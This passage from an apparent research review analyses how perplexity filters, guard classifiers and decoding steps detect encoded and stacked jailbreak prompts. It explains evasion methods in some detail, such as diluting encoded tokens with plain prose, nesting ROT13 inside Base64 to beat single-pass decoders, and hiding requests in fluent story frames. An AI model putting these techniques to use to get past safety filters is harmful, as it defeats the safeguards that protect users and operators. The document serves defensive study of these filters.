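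If the attacker encodes the request first and then puts it in a story, the ordinary prose lowers the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt contains 40 encoded tokens with an average negative log-probability of 6. On their own, they have a perplexity of $e^{6} \approx 403$. The attacker surrounds them with 160 tokens of plain prose that average 3. The average for the whole prompt is

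$$\frac{40 \times 6 + 160 \times 3}{200} = 3.6,$$

and its perplexity is $e^{3.6} \approx 37$. A filter with a threshold of 100 would flag the encoded request alone but pass the full prompt. The prose alone would score about 20, so the encoded fifth of the prompt barely stands out.

Plain text can dilute the average number of characters per token in the same way. If the 40 encoded tokens average 2 characters and the 160 plain ones average 4.5, the whole prompt averages $(80 + 720)/200 = 4.0$. That is well above GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92, so the filter would treat the prompt as ordinary text.

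### Scoring short windows

The usual answer to dilution is to score short stretches of the prompt separately and flag the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. Jain and colleagues cut the text into consecutive chunks of ten tokens. Mura and colleagues instead moved a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time, so that a chunk boundary could not split an odd string in two. With a window of $W$ tokens, the score is

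$$\text{MaxPPL}_W(x) = \max_{j} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

In the invented example, a ten-token window entirely within the encoded part would score about 403, however much prose surrounds it. A window with five encoded and five plain tokens would average 4.5 and score about 90, below the threshold of 100. Encoded stretches much shorter than the window can therefore still escape detection.

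Mura and colleagues measured this effect on real attacks. One method added only a string of odd tokens to the request. Another combined a similar string, about 25 tokens long, with a fluent template of about 500 tokens. The second is a stacked attack in the broad sense, although its string steers the model and does not encode the request. The table gives attack success rates against Vicuna-13B, an older open model, with every threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.5%:

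| Attack | No filter | Whole-prompt average | Ten-token windows, scored by Vicuna | Ten-token windows, scored by a Llama 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd string only | 89.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long template and odd string | 84.9% | 84.9% | 66.0% | 3.1% |

The filter that averaged scores over the whole prompt stopped every otherwise successful attack that used only the odd string, but none that also used the template. The two attack methods produced different strings, so this comparison is less strict than the four-cell test, but it is direct evidence that ordinary prose can hide a string from such a filter. Scoring the prompt in windows helped against the combined attack, though much of the improvement came from using a different model to compute the scores. With windows scored by Llama 3, the combined attack succeeded at most 3.1% of the time on any of the thirteen models that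 Mura and colleagues attacked.

Checking a prompt in windows tends to cause more false alarms than checking it as a whole. An average over ten tokens varies more than one over a whole prompt, so a typo or a product code can push it past the threshold. A long prompt also contains many windows, any of which could trigger the filter. If one harmless ten-token window in a thousand exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, a 200-token prompt split into 20 windows has a false alarm rate of about 2%, and a 2,000-token document split into 200 windows has a rate of about 18%.

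Jain and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary instructions, using five models to compute perplexity. The average rate rose from 6.3% when filters scored whole prompts to 8.9% when they scored windows. With Guanaco, it rose from 5.7% to 16.2%, but with ChatGLM it fell from 4.4% to 2.5%. Each filter had its own threshold, so these figures reflect calibration as well as the use of windows. An operator can keep the false alarm rate constant by raising the threshold for windows, as Mura and colleagues did, but the filter then misses text that is only mildly unusual.

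Windowed filters also hold up better against an adaptive attacker. Jain and colleagues changed the search algorithm to look for strings that had lower perplexity and still jailbroke the model. At one setting, almost all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. That result applies to a search method from 2023 that had difficulty producing fluent text.

Zychlinski and Kainan suggest measuring characters per token over a sliding window of five tokens. Their filter could recognise encoded prompts as short as about three tokens, which suggests a short window could work. However, a price, a date or a line of code can also have very few characters across five tokens. Without a false alarm rate for ordinary prompts, it is unclear whether the windowed version would be practical.

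*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* labels individual tokens instead of using a fixed window. It combines each token's probability with information about its neighbours, since odd tokens tend to occur together. This could locate an odd string of any length, but only if the string is hard to predict.

### Fluent attacks and harmless encodings

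These filters miss harmful requests written in fluent prose. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 Google study, tested a perplexity filter on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model retrieves, such as an email. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, the filter caught 69% to 75% of attacks made of random tokens, but none of the attacks from two methods that write natural language.

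Perplexity filters also miss jailbreaks written by people. Alon and Kamfonas found that these prompts had perplexities similar to ordinary text, and even a classifier that also considered length missed all 23 in its test set. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a filter with ten-token windows on 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. Testing six open models and five filter thresholds gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, and the attack succeeded in 346.

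Some of those jailbreaks stack several frames. One that Pratap and colleagues print in abridged form combines a survival story, a cast of expert characters and instructions about the format of the answer. Every layer is ordinary English, so adding layers gives the filter nothing unusual to measure. The study does not report results by number of layers, but the filter detected none of the jailbreaks at any threshold, so the number of layers cannot have affected detection. Attackers can also avoid odd strings by changing a few words, and Mura and colleagues found that such attacks kept most of their success under windowed scoring.

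These filters also cannot tell harmful encoded text from harmless encoded text. The labels in Zychlinski and Kainan's dataset record only whether a prompt is encoded, so the accuracy of over 99% measures how well the filter recognises encodings. Many of the underlying prompts are ordinary requests, including instructions about a video game. The question about the library's opening hours, written in ROT13, would score much like a harmful request of similar length. The filter's harm gap on encoded prompts should therefore be close to zero, although Zychlinski and Kainan did not measure it.

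How much false positives matter depends on who uses the protected model. A shop's customer service assistant may receive almost no encoded text, so blocking all of it would inconvenience few people. But programmers routinely paste in Base64 data, and a perplexity filter based on an English model can also flag prompts written in other languages. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting about one in ten harmless prompts untenable, and suggested passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead.

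## Trained guard classifiers

Guard classifiers learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, whereas statistical filters measure how unusual a prompt looks. A guard classifier can therefore, in principle, flag a fluent request for malware and let a harmless line of Base64 through. How well it handles stacked attacks depends on which features of the text it relies on and whether it can recognise combinations of obfuscation methods missing from its training examples.

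### How a classifier labels a prompt

Llama Guard is a generative classifier, a language model fine-tuned to answer with a label. Oblakov and colleagues built HiveTraceGuard-Pro the same way, starting from the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. The classifier receives a safety policy, the conversation and a marker showing which message to judge, then produces a single token that stands for "safe" or "unsafe".

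Like any language model, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce next. If $z_u$ is the logit for "unsafe" and $z_s$ the logit for "safe", the classifier's score is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}.$$

HiveTraceGuard-Pro flags a prompt when $p$ is above 0.5, which happens whenever $z_u$ is larger than $z_s$.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct label more probable. Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 464,092 examples in Russian and English. Where possible, they paired each harmful example with a harmless one on a related subject, because a classifier trained on data that mentions drugs only in harmful requests may flag every mention of drugs. On their main Russian test, the original Qwen model missed 93% of harmful requests when given only an instruction to act as a guard. The trained classifier missed 11.4%, although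 the two setups also used different prompts.

Meta's Prompt Guard is an encoder classifier. It processes the whole text at once and assigns a probability to each of a few fixed labels, without generating any text. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the larger of which is about a hundredth the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard classifies content against a list of harm categories, while Prompt Guard is mainly meant to detect signs of an attack technique.

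A classifier's label names may not match what it has learned to detect. The first Prompt Guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and prompt injections, but *PromptShield* (2025) reports that the model labelled the input "hello!" as an injection. Prompt Guard's developers explained that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what researchers mean by prompt injection.

Small classifiers are fast enough to check every prompt. In one test run, HiveTraceGuard-Pro took a median of 14.3 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 152.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, another generative classifier.

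### Unfamiliar tokens

*DecipherGuard* reports that Llama Guard is weak on encoded prompts. This may be because encoding breaks words into fragments, and a classifier that has learned how words relate to harm can make little use of the fragments.

Even a small change to a familiar obfuscation method can make a classifier miss harmful prompts. Oblakov and colleagues trained their classifier on Russian text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, but an early version of the training data had different substitutions for a few letters than the test data. The classifier trained on that version missed 67.5% of the harmful test prompts obfuscated this way. After they aligned the substitutions and rebalanced the training examples, the classifier missed 12.5%. Several things changed at once, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference. Still, the early classifier seems to have learned one set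 of substitutions better than it learned to read mistyped text in general.

A classifier can sometimes detect disguises that were missing from its training data. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained without examples that had been deliberately lower-cased or informally reworded. It still caught nearly all the lower-case requests, but missed almost a third of the reworded ones. Informal rewording uses ordinary words, so unfamiliar tokens are probably not the main reason for those misses.

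Each of these prompts used only one obfuscation method. If an attacker encodes an entire stacked prompt, it should be about as hard to classify as any other text in that encoding. If the attacker encodes only the request and puts it in a story, the classifier can read the story but not the request, and may classify the prompt based on the harmless story.

### Surface cues

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how surrounding text affects three encoder classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. The study concerns prompt injection, so it applies to stacked jailbreaks only by analogy. Biswas took harmlessly worded instructions meant to redirect a model and placed them inside ordinary documents. ProtectAI-v2's average attack score fell from 0.523 for the instructions alone to 0.070 when they were inside the documents.

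Instructions surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text scored 0.007 on average, while those with the same amount of neutral padding scored 0.600, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The larger Prompt Guard gave these instructions scores near zero with or without a document. It gave somewhat higher scores to instructions with harmful content, which suggests it was responding to harmful wording rather than to the attempt to redirect the model.

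Surface cues also cause false alarms. Biswas ran the classifiers on 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of them, the larger Prompt Guard flagged 19%, and the smaller one flagged 13%.

Generative classifiers depend on context too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added background documents of the kind a system retrieves to help a model answer a question. The added text changed 3% to 24% of verdicts on prompts, depending on the classifier, with an average of 10.9%. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. A fictional frame could have a similar effect because it also surrounds a request with harmless text, though the documents in this study were not jailbreak frames.

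A disguise can also make a classifier flag both harmful and harmless requests more often. When Oblakov and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 on plain Russian requests, it flagged 62% of the harmful ones and 7% of the harmless ones. With one disguise added, those rates rose to 84% and 24%.

### The number of combinations

Developers can add examples of each known transformation to the training data, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With $n$ transformations, the number of ordered stacks of $k$ different ones is

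$$\frac{n!}{(n-k)!} = n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1).$$

Twelve transformations yield 132 ordered pairs, 1,320 ordered triples and 11,880 ordered stacks of four. To get 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples of each stack, a developer would need 26,400 examples for the pairs and 264,000 for the triples, which is more than half the size of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training set. The real number of variants is larger because a transformation such as a cipher or a fictional story can take many forms.

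Most of the pairs of obfuscation methods that Bugnot and colleagues tested did not raise the attack success rate, but those that worked on one model often failed on another. A classifier that guards several models would therefore need to cover pairs that don't help attackers against some of them.

Prompts in older safety datasets combined far fewer tactics than the jailbreaks people actually wrote. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) counted the tactics in 16,854 jailbreak prompts from real conversations with chatbots and found an average of 6.3 per prompt. Three public datasets for safety training averaged between 1.8 and 2.1. A "tactic" is a narrower unit than a "transformation", since it can be as small as a disclaimer or a joke. These datasets were also made for training language models to refuse, not for training detectors.

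Larger classifiers may learn more from the same kinds of examples. In Oblakov and colleagues' tests on requests disguised with a single method, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen missed 21% of harmful requests and flagged 12% of harmless ones, while the 8-billion-parameter version missed 15% and flagged 5%. This suggests that the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training is partly due to its small size, although Oblakov and colleagues ran each classifier only once.

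Another approach is to first rewrite the input into a structure that is easier to assess, so that the classifier has fewer forms to handle. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) propose such a guard in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. They found that models that were safe with one structure of a request could be unsafe with another that had the same meaning, such as a translation or a version spread over several turns.

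### A test on composed prompts

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of detectors on stacked prompts in *The Art of the Jailbreak*. They combined 125 harmful requests about cyberattacks with 912 "strategies", each a set of several tactics, and ran three classifiers on both the plain requests and the stacked versions. One strategy, for example, combines forceful wording, a deceptive frame and a prescribed opening for the reply. Added context and role-play were the most common tactics, so the results mainly concern stacked frames and provide little evidence about encodings.

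The table gives the share of prompts that each classifier flagged, calculated from the counts in the paper, with the plain version first and the composed version second:

| Type of request | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Prompt Guard 2, 86M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 99% → 52% | 99% → 70% | 0% → 66% |
| Password cracking | 91% → 55% | 100% → 63% | 0% → 61% |
| Privilege escalation | 99% → 55% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 71% |
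| Data theft | 100% → 56% | 67% → 66% | 0% → 61% |
| Malware | 87% → 53% | 34% → 61% | 2% → 61% |
| Social engineering | 63% → 48% | 9% → 62% | 0% → 56% |
| **All requests, including other types** | **84.7% → 52.7%** | **32.1% → 61.6%** | **1.8% → 60.0%** |

Composition made Llama Guard 3 miss more requests of every type, but both Prompt Guards flagged composed prompts much more often overall. Hossain and colleagues write that the smaller Prompt Guard tended to label composed prompts as benign, especially those about backdoors, password cracking and privilege escalation. Their counts contradict this, since the classifier flagged 63% to 71% of composed prompts in each of these categories. Composition did lower its detection rate for backdoors and password cracking, but raised it for privilege escalation.

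The difference between the two families makes sense given what each is designed to detect. A plain request for malware has harmful content but no jailbreak technique, so Llama Guard is likely to flag it and Prompt Guard may not. Stacking several tactics obscures the harmful content but also makes the jailbreak attempt easier to detect. The smaller Prompt Guard's detection rates varied from 0% to 100% across types of plain request, but only from 53% to 71% across composed ones, excluding a category with just two prompts. Its verdicts on composed prompts therefore seem to depend more on the tactics than on the request.

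That would be a problem if Prompt Guard reacted the same way to harmless prompts that use these tactics, such as ordinary role-play. The test included no harmless prompts, so it gives no false alarm rates. It also included no versions of the prompts with only one tactic, so it cannot show whether Llama Guard's losses come from the combination or from one especially effective tactic.

The rates for plain requests are less precise than the total of 114,912 prompts suggests, because each of the 125 requests appears to count 912 times. Some categories seem to rest on a single request, which would explain rates of exactly 0% or 100%. Judging by the examples that Hossain and colleagues print, some requests may also not have been harmful. The example for privilege escalation is a question about vulnerabilities in Linux and how to protect systems against them, which a classifier would be right to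 let through. They may, however, have softened the examples for publication.

### Training on combined tactics

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* introduced a way to produce training examples that cover many combinations of tactics without listing every combination. The researchers identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 real jailbreak prompts. They then had GPT-4 search the full set of prompts for these and new tactics, which produced about 5,700 distinct clusters of tactics.

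A language model wrote each training example by rewriting a plain harmful request with several randomly chosen tactics. One filter removed prompts that had drifted off topic, and another removed prompts that no longer carried much risk. The filters checked whether the rewritten prompt kept the original request, but not whether it used every chosen tactic.

The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompt-response pairs. It includes four kinds of prompts: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble them, harmful requests rewritten with tactics, and harmless requests rewritten in the same way. The last kind teaches a model that role-play or an elaborate story is not harmful in itself.

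The researchers used the data to train language models to refuse, not to train a detector. Training on either plain or rewritten requests improved the models' handling of the other kind, but training on both worked best. The models needed all four kinds of prompt to resist attacks without refusing too many harmless requests.

Newer research suggests the benefit can extend to unfamiliar attacks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) broke earlier jailbreaks into basic skills and found they could describe newer attacks as combinations of a few of them. This worked better as they included more skills. They then trained models on varied combinations of skills instead of complete attacks.

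This training made the models substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while keeping unnecessary refusals low. Dabas and colleagues also found that covering more skills was important, and that adding data alone was not enough. If detectors learn in the same way, a developer would need examples of all the main transformations in varied combinations, but not of all 1,320 triples.

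That is still an inference, because Dabas and colleagues studied the protected model's own refusals. To test it directly, researchers could train a detector on some combinations of transformations, then measure its detection and false alarm rates on other combinations of the same ones. They would also have to keep the wording of each transformation similar, since the keyboard example shows that a small variation can matter as much as a new combination.

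There are theoretical reasons to expect the problem to persist. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models a contest between a defender and an attacker who hides harmful intent by combining skills, and concludes that the attacker has inherent advantages.

### Retraining as attacks change

Developers can also update a classifier after new attacks appear. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The jailbreaks were human-written templates into which an attacker can insert any harmful request. At least some stack several frames. For example, one popular template combined a persona, an invented history of a special mode and instructions about the form of the reply. The study does not report results by number of layers.

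A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained their classifier every week on its own labels. The classifier labelled the week's new prompts, and they added those labels to the training data as if they were correct. This worked as well as retraining with human labels for every earlier prompt. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, the detectors compared as follows:

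| Detector | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 86.9% |
| Baseline classifier | 98.0% |
| Active monitoring | 95.9% |
| Classifier retrained on its own labels | 99.8% |

Retraining also helped at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%, where it reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

Retraining a classifier on its own labels works only when attacks change gradually. If the classifier recognises most variants of a new template, their labels help it learn to recognise the rest. If it labels a completely new attack as harmless, retraining reinforces the error. Adding one more frame to a familiar template may be a gradual change, but encoding the whole template in a cipher probably is not. Piet and colleagues tested neither case, and they assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector.

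Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring to detect new attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak template from the request inside it, combines the template with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It caught some attacks that the retrained classifier missed, including strings produced by automated search. They recommend using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms to supply training labels by itself.

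Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for signs that a whole series of attack prompts comes from an unfamiliar method. For each known method $k$, they measure how far a prompt $x$ lies from earlier examples of that method, using the protected model's hidden states. They then compute

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of earlier examples at least as far away as } x}{1 + \text{total number of earlier examples}}.$$

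A small $p_k(x)$ means the prompt does not look like method $k$. For each known method, the monitor averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts, then keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best. If this average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and sends all further prompts for stricter review.

Qian and colleagues tested this monitor and a variant that uses the whole history of prompts. Adding either one to Prompt Guard 2 or to another defence raised the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks sent for review by 7 to 10 percentage points. The monitor needs several attacks in a row, so it cannot stop someone who succeeds on the first attempt. A new stack of familiar transformations might count as an unfamiliar method if it changes the hidden states enough.

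### Confident misses

Operators often treat a classifier's score as a measure of confidence, for example by sending only uncertain cases for a second check. This works only if missed attacks tend to have scores near the threshold. Biswas tested this for the three encoder classifiers, again on prompt injection as well as ordinary jailbreaks, and not on prompts stacked for the purpose. He set each classifier's threshold $t$ so that it flagged 1% of one set of harmless prompts, then used the same threshold on other kinds of attack. He defined severity as the average confidence with which a classifier missed attacks:

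$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i),$$

where $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ is the attack score that the classifier gave to attack $i$. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

High severity was partly built into the method because the thresholds were very low. For the larger Prompt Guard, $t$ was 0.004, so any attack it missed must have scored below 0.004 and had a severity above 0.996. The thresholds for the other two classifiers guaranteed a severity above 0.97 for any missed attack.

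The larger Prompt Guard's attack score averaged about 0.003 on hidden instructions that changed a model's behaviour without asking for anything harmful. A second check reserved for scores near 0.5 would have examined almost none of these instructions.

This problem does not always show up in a common test of calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier gives a group of prompts a score of 0.1, about 10% of them are attacks. On one set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, the larger Prompt Guard's average calibration error was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The attacks made up 7% of the set, so scoring all of them near zero could add only about 0.07 to the overall error.

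The classifiers did much better on ordinary jailbreaks. ProtectAI-v2 missed 13.6% of them, the larger Prompt Guard 1.0% and the smaller one 8.3%. But the two Prompt Guards also flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in that dataset. Biswas had set their thresholds to give a false alarm rate of 1% on other prompts.

To find out whether the missed attacks were dangerous, Biswas ran 210 prompt injections against two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the share that succeeded against the larger model:

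| Classifier | Success rate of missed attacks | Success rate of caught attacks | Share of successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 44% | 37% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 42% | 27% | 97% |

The attacks that the classifiers missed worked about as often as those they caught. The confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap in every row, and the 27% for the smallest classifier is based on only 11 caught attacks. The sample is too small to rule out moderate differences, but there is no sign that the missed attacks were mainly weak ones.

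For these injections, multiplying a classifier's miss rate by the overall attack success rate gives a reasonable estimate of the share of attacks that both evade the classifier and work. ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of the attacks, and 41% of all attacks worked on the larger model, so the estimate is 28%. The measured share was 26%. This method could be wrong for stacked jailbreaks, where one layer can confuse both the classifier and the protected model.

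## Decoding a prompt before classifying it

A classifier does not have to learn every encoding if a decoding step can undo the encoding first. Guard classifiers need this step for ciphers. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the guard classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard 100 harmful prompts in each of 19 encodings, one encoding at a time. Neither classifier flagged more than two of the 100 prompts in any genuine cipher.

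Perfect decoding gives the classifier the original text, so the classifier still makes the same errors it makes on plain text. In the same study, WildGuard flagged 45 of 100 harmless plain-English prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. It would flag the same 45 if they were encoded and then perfectly decoded.

### The DecipherGuard study

*DecipherGuard* adds a decoding step to Llama Guard 3. Researchers at two Australian universities and the toll-road operator Transurban designed it so that companies could run it on their own computers. They applied ten types of attack to each of 1,879 harmful prompts from four public collections, producing 18,790 disguised prompts. Three types convert the whole request into Base64, a Caesar cipher or Zulu. Five use fixed templates such as personas and nested stories, and two hide the request in code. Some templates combine several instructions,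 but none of the ten types puts one encoding inside another. The researchers also used 2,000 harmless prompts, all in plain English.

They first tested four existing detectors:

| Detector | Detection rate, plain prompts | Detection rate, disguised prompts | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.64% | 57.48% | 0.13% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 76.64% | 39.19% | 0.90% |
| Perplexity filter | 15.86% | 28.67% | 26.75% |
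| Perspective API | 3.51% | 15.76% | not reported |

The perplexity filter flagged more attacks once they were disguised, since encoded text looks unusual, but it flagged harmless prompts almost as often. Perspective API, which scores toxic language, also flagged more prompts once they were disguised. The researchers attribute this to toxic wording in several of the templates, since politely worded harmful requests mostly passed.

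They then added two components to Llama Guard 3. One was the decoding step. The other was fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights (here about 0.06% of the model) and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows detection rates on the prompts they had kept back for testing:

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 alone | With decoding and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
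| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten attack types | 57.65% | 94.05% |

Base64 and a Caesar cipher are both exactly reversible, and the researchers applied them to the same requests. The 14-point difference between them therefore probably comes from prompts where the decoder failed to find the right shift. Translation from Zulu can lose or change meaning, which may explain why the rate for Zulu is lowest.

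### How much of the gain came from decoding

The researchers also tested each component separately. They report false alarm rates for only the first and last versions below, but the other two can be calculated from a combined score they give for all four, $\sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$.

| Version | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 0.13% |
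| With decoding | 76.23% | about 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | about 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.12% |

By itself, decoding raised detection by 18.6 percentage points. The most it could have achieved was to bring the three encoded types up to the 81.64% that Llama Guard 3 reached on plain prompts. Averaged over all ten types, that would have been a gain of

$$\frac{3 \times 81.64 - (2.55 + 4.84 + 32.73)}{10} \approx 20.5$$

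points. The decoding step delivered about nine-tenths of this, assuming that it left the other seven types unchanged.

Decoding added only 1.7 points once the classifier had been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned classifier must already have flagged most of the encoded prompts without decoding. Even if it had caught every prompt of the other seven types, an overall rate of 92.31% would require an average of at least 74% on the three encoded types.

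The system may have learned to read the encodings, or simply that encoded text is unsafe. The training data could have taught it either, because every example was an attack labelled "unsafe". The training and test sets also contained the same underlying requests under different disguises. Since the training examples covered all ten attack types in the test, the 94.05% result does not show how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

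The false alarm rate of 1.12% covers only plain English prompts. Measuring the harm gap would require tests on encoded harmless prompts, which the researchers leave to future work.

A smaller test isolates the decoding step better. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for Base64 inside a prompt, decodes it and adds the marker "DECODED". A compact model then converts the text into a list of 384 numbers, and a simple classifier scores them. The detector caught 7 of 100 harmful Base64 prompts without decoding and all 100 with it. The decoding and other text checks took less than 0.1 milliseconds per prompt. This test also had no harmless Base64 prompts, so the marker itself could have contributed to the higher scores.

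### One pass over two layers

The published algorithm for *DecipherGuard* undoes at most one obfuscation method per prompt. It first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that works, it sends the result to the classifier and skips the remaining checks. If decoding fails, the algorithm identifies the language and translates the text if it is Zulu. For any other language, it tries each possible Caesar shift until a language detector labels the result English.

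Suppose someone applies ROT13 to the library question and then encodes the result in Base64:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | When does the library open on Saturday? |
| After ROT13 | Jura qbrf gur yvoenel bcra ba Fngheqnl? |
| After Base64 | SnVyYSBxYnJmIGd1ciB5dm9lbmVsIGJjcmEgYmEgRm5naGVxbmw/ |

The algorithm decodes the last line and gives the classifier the middle one. It never reaches the Caesar check, which could have undone the ROT13 because ROT13 is a Caesar shift of 13.

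This is an inference from the algorithm, since *DecipherGuard* reports no tests with nested encodings. The classifier might still flag a harmful, half-decoded prompt because its fine-tuning included Caesar ciphers. But it would then be responding to encoding that the decoding step was supposed to remove, so it might flag the library question too.

The stopping rule can also fail. If someone translates the library question into German before applying ROT13, the correct shift produces German, but the algorithm checks for English, so it would try every shift without accepting the right one. Accepting any language the classifier can handle would fix this case, but it would also create more chances for a wrong shift to pass as real text.

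A decoder can miss encoded text when the rest of the prompt is readable. *DecipherGuard* tests the whole prompt for Base64, so it would probably not detect one encoded line in a story, and the line would reach the classifier still encoded. Reflex-Guard searches for encoded passages within the prompt, which suits this kind of stacked attack better.

With the layers in the opposite order, decoding recovers the story, but the classifier still has to recognise the request inside it. At its default threshold of 0.25, Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 harmful prompts that hid a request in a harmless-looking template, even though the prompts were not encoded.

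Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts. But the classifier's precision at the higher threshold of 0.25 implies more than 100 false alarms on those prompts, and lowering a threshold cannot remove false alarms, so the two results contradict each other.

### Decoding until nothing changes

To catch nested encodings, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) recommend in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* applying every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning the result at each level. They did not test this method or any compound encoding. Their paper covers shopping agents, AI systems that buy things for a user, and the instructions a dishonest merchant might hide in a product description, which is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. Their text scanner caught lookalike letters and invisible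 characters but missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding, which writes characters as percent signs followed by codes.

For a jailbreak detector, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Start with the original prompt as the only version.
2. Apply every decoder to each new version, including any encoded passages inside it.
3. Keep each result that is readable and differs from all earlier versions.
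4. Repeat until no new versions appear or the process reaches a maximum depth.
5. Classify every version, including the original.

Comparing each decoded result with all earlier versions of the prompt prevents an endless loop. Applying ROT13 twice restores the starting text, so a program that stops only when the text stops changing could alternate between two versions forever.

The maximum depth limits the work that an attacker can cause. If each of $n$ decoders produced a new version from every input, the number of versions to depth $d$ would be

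$$1 + n + n^2 + \dots + n^d.$$

Five decoders and a depth of three give $1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156$ versions, including the original. If the Caesar decoder returns all 25 shifts instead of choosing one, it counts as 25 decoders. With the other four, that gives up to 25,260 versions, although many would be duplicates because two Caesar shifts in a row equal a single shift.

Classifying the versions takes much longer than producing them. At its median speed, HiveTraceGuard-Pro would take about 2.2 seconds to classify 156 versions one after another, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen would take about 24 seconds. Those are worst cases, because most decoders fail on most text. An ordinary question would usually produce one version, and the doubly encoded library question could produce as few as three.

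A depth limit also creates a new way for the detector to fail, because a prompt with more layers than the limit is still encoded when decoding stops. The detector could send such prompts for review. Few ordinary users encode a message four times, so this should cause little inconvenience, though none of these studies has measured it.

### Keeping the original text

*DecipherGuard* replaces the prompt with its decoded version. This is risky because a wrong decoding can turn a prompt that the classifier would have flagged into one that it passes. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which checks shell commands before an AI agent runs them, avoids this problem. It checks the original command along with every version that its nine rewriting methods produce and uses the most severe verdict, so decoding can add warnings but not remove them.

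The same rule works for a classifier that gives scores. If $V(x)$ is the set of versions of prompt $x$, including the original, and $s(v)$ is the score of version $v$, the detector uses

$$S(x) = \max_{v \in V(x)} s(v).$$

Adding a version to $V(x)$ cannot lower this maximum, so at a fixed threshold a new decoder cannot make the detector miss an attack it used to catch. Louck and colleagues prove the same property for their scanner and conclude that another check can only increase detection. The proof also applies to harmless text, so another check can never reduce false alarms.

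Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, measured both effects. They used a language model to transcribe and decode prompts before five guard classifiers saw them. The attacks were eleven separate disguises, five of them in text and six in images, and the study counted a request as broken if any one of the eleven obtained a harmful answer. These results therefore come from a choice among mostly single disguises, with one round of decoding, and not from nested encodings. The table shows two of the classifiers, with the same protected model:

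| Classifier | What it checked | Requests broken | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Original text | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard | Decoded text | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard | Decoded text and text before decoding | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original text | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Decoded text | 78% | 33.2% |
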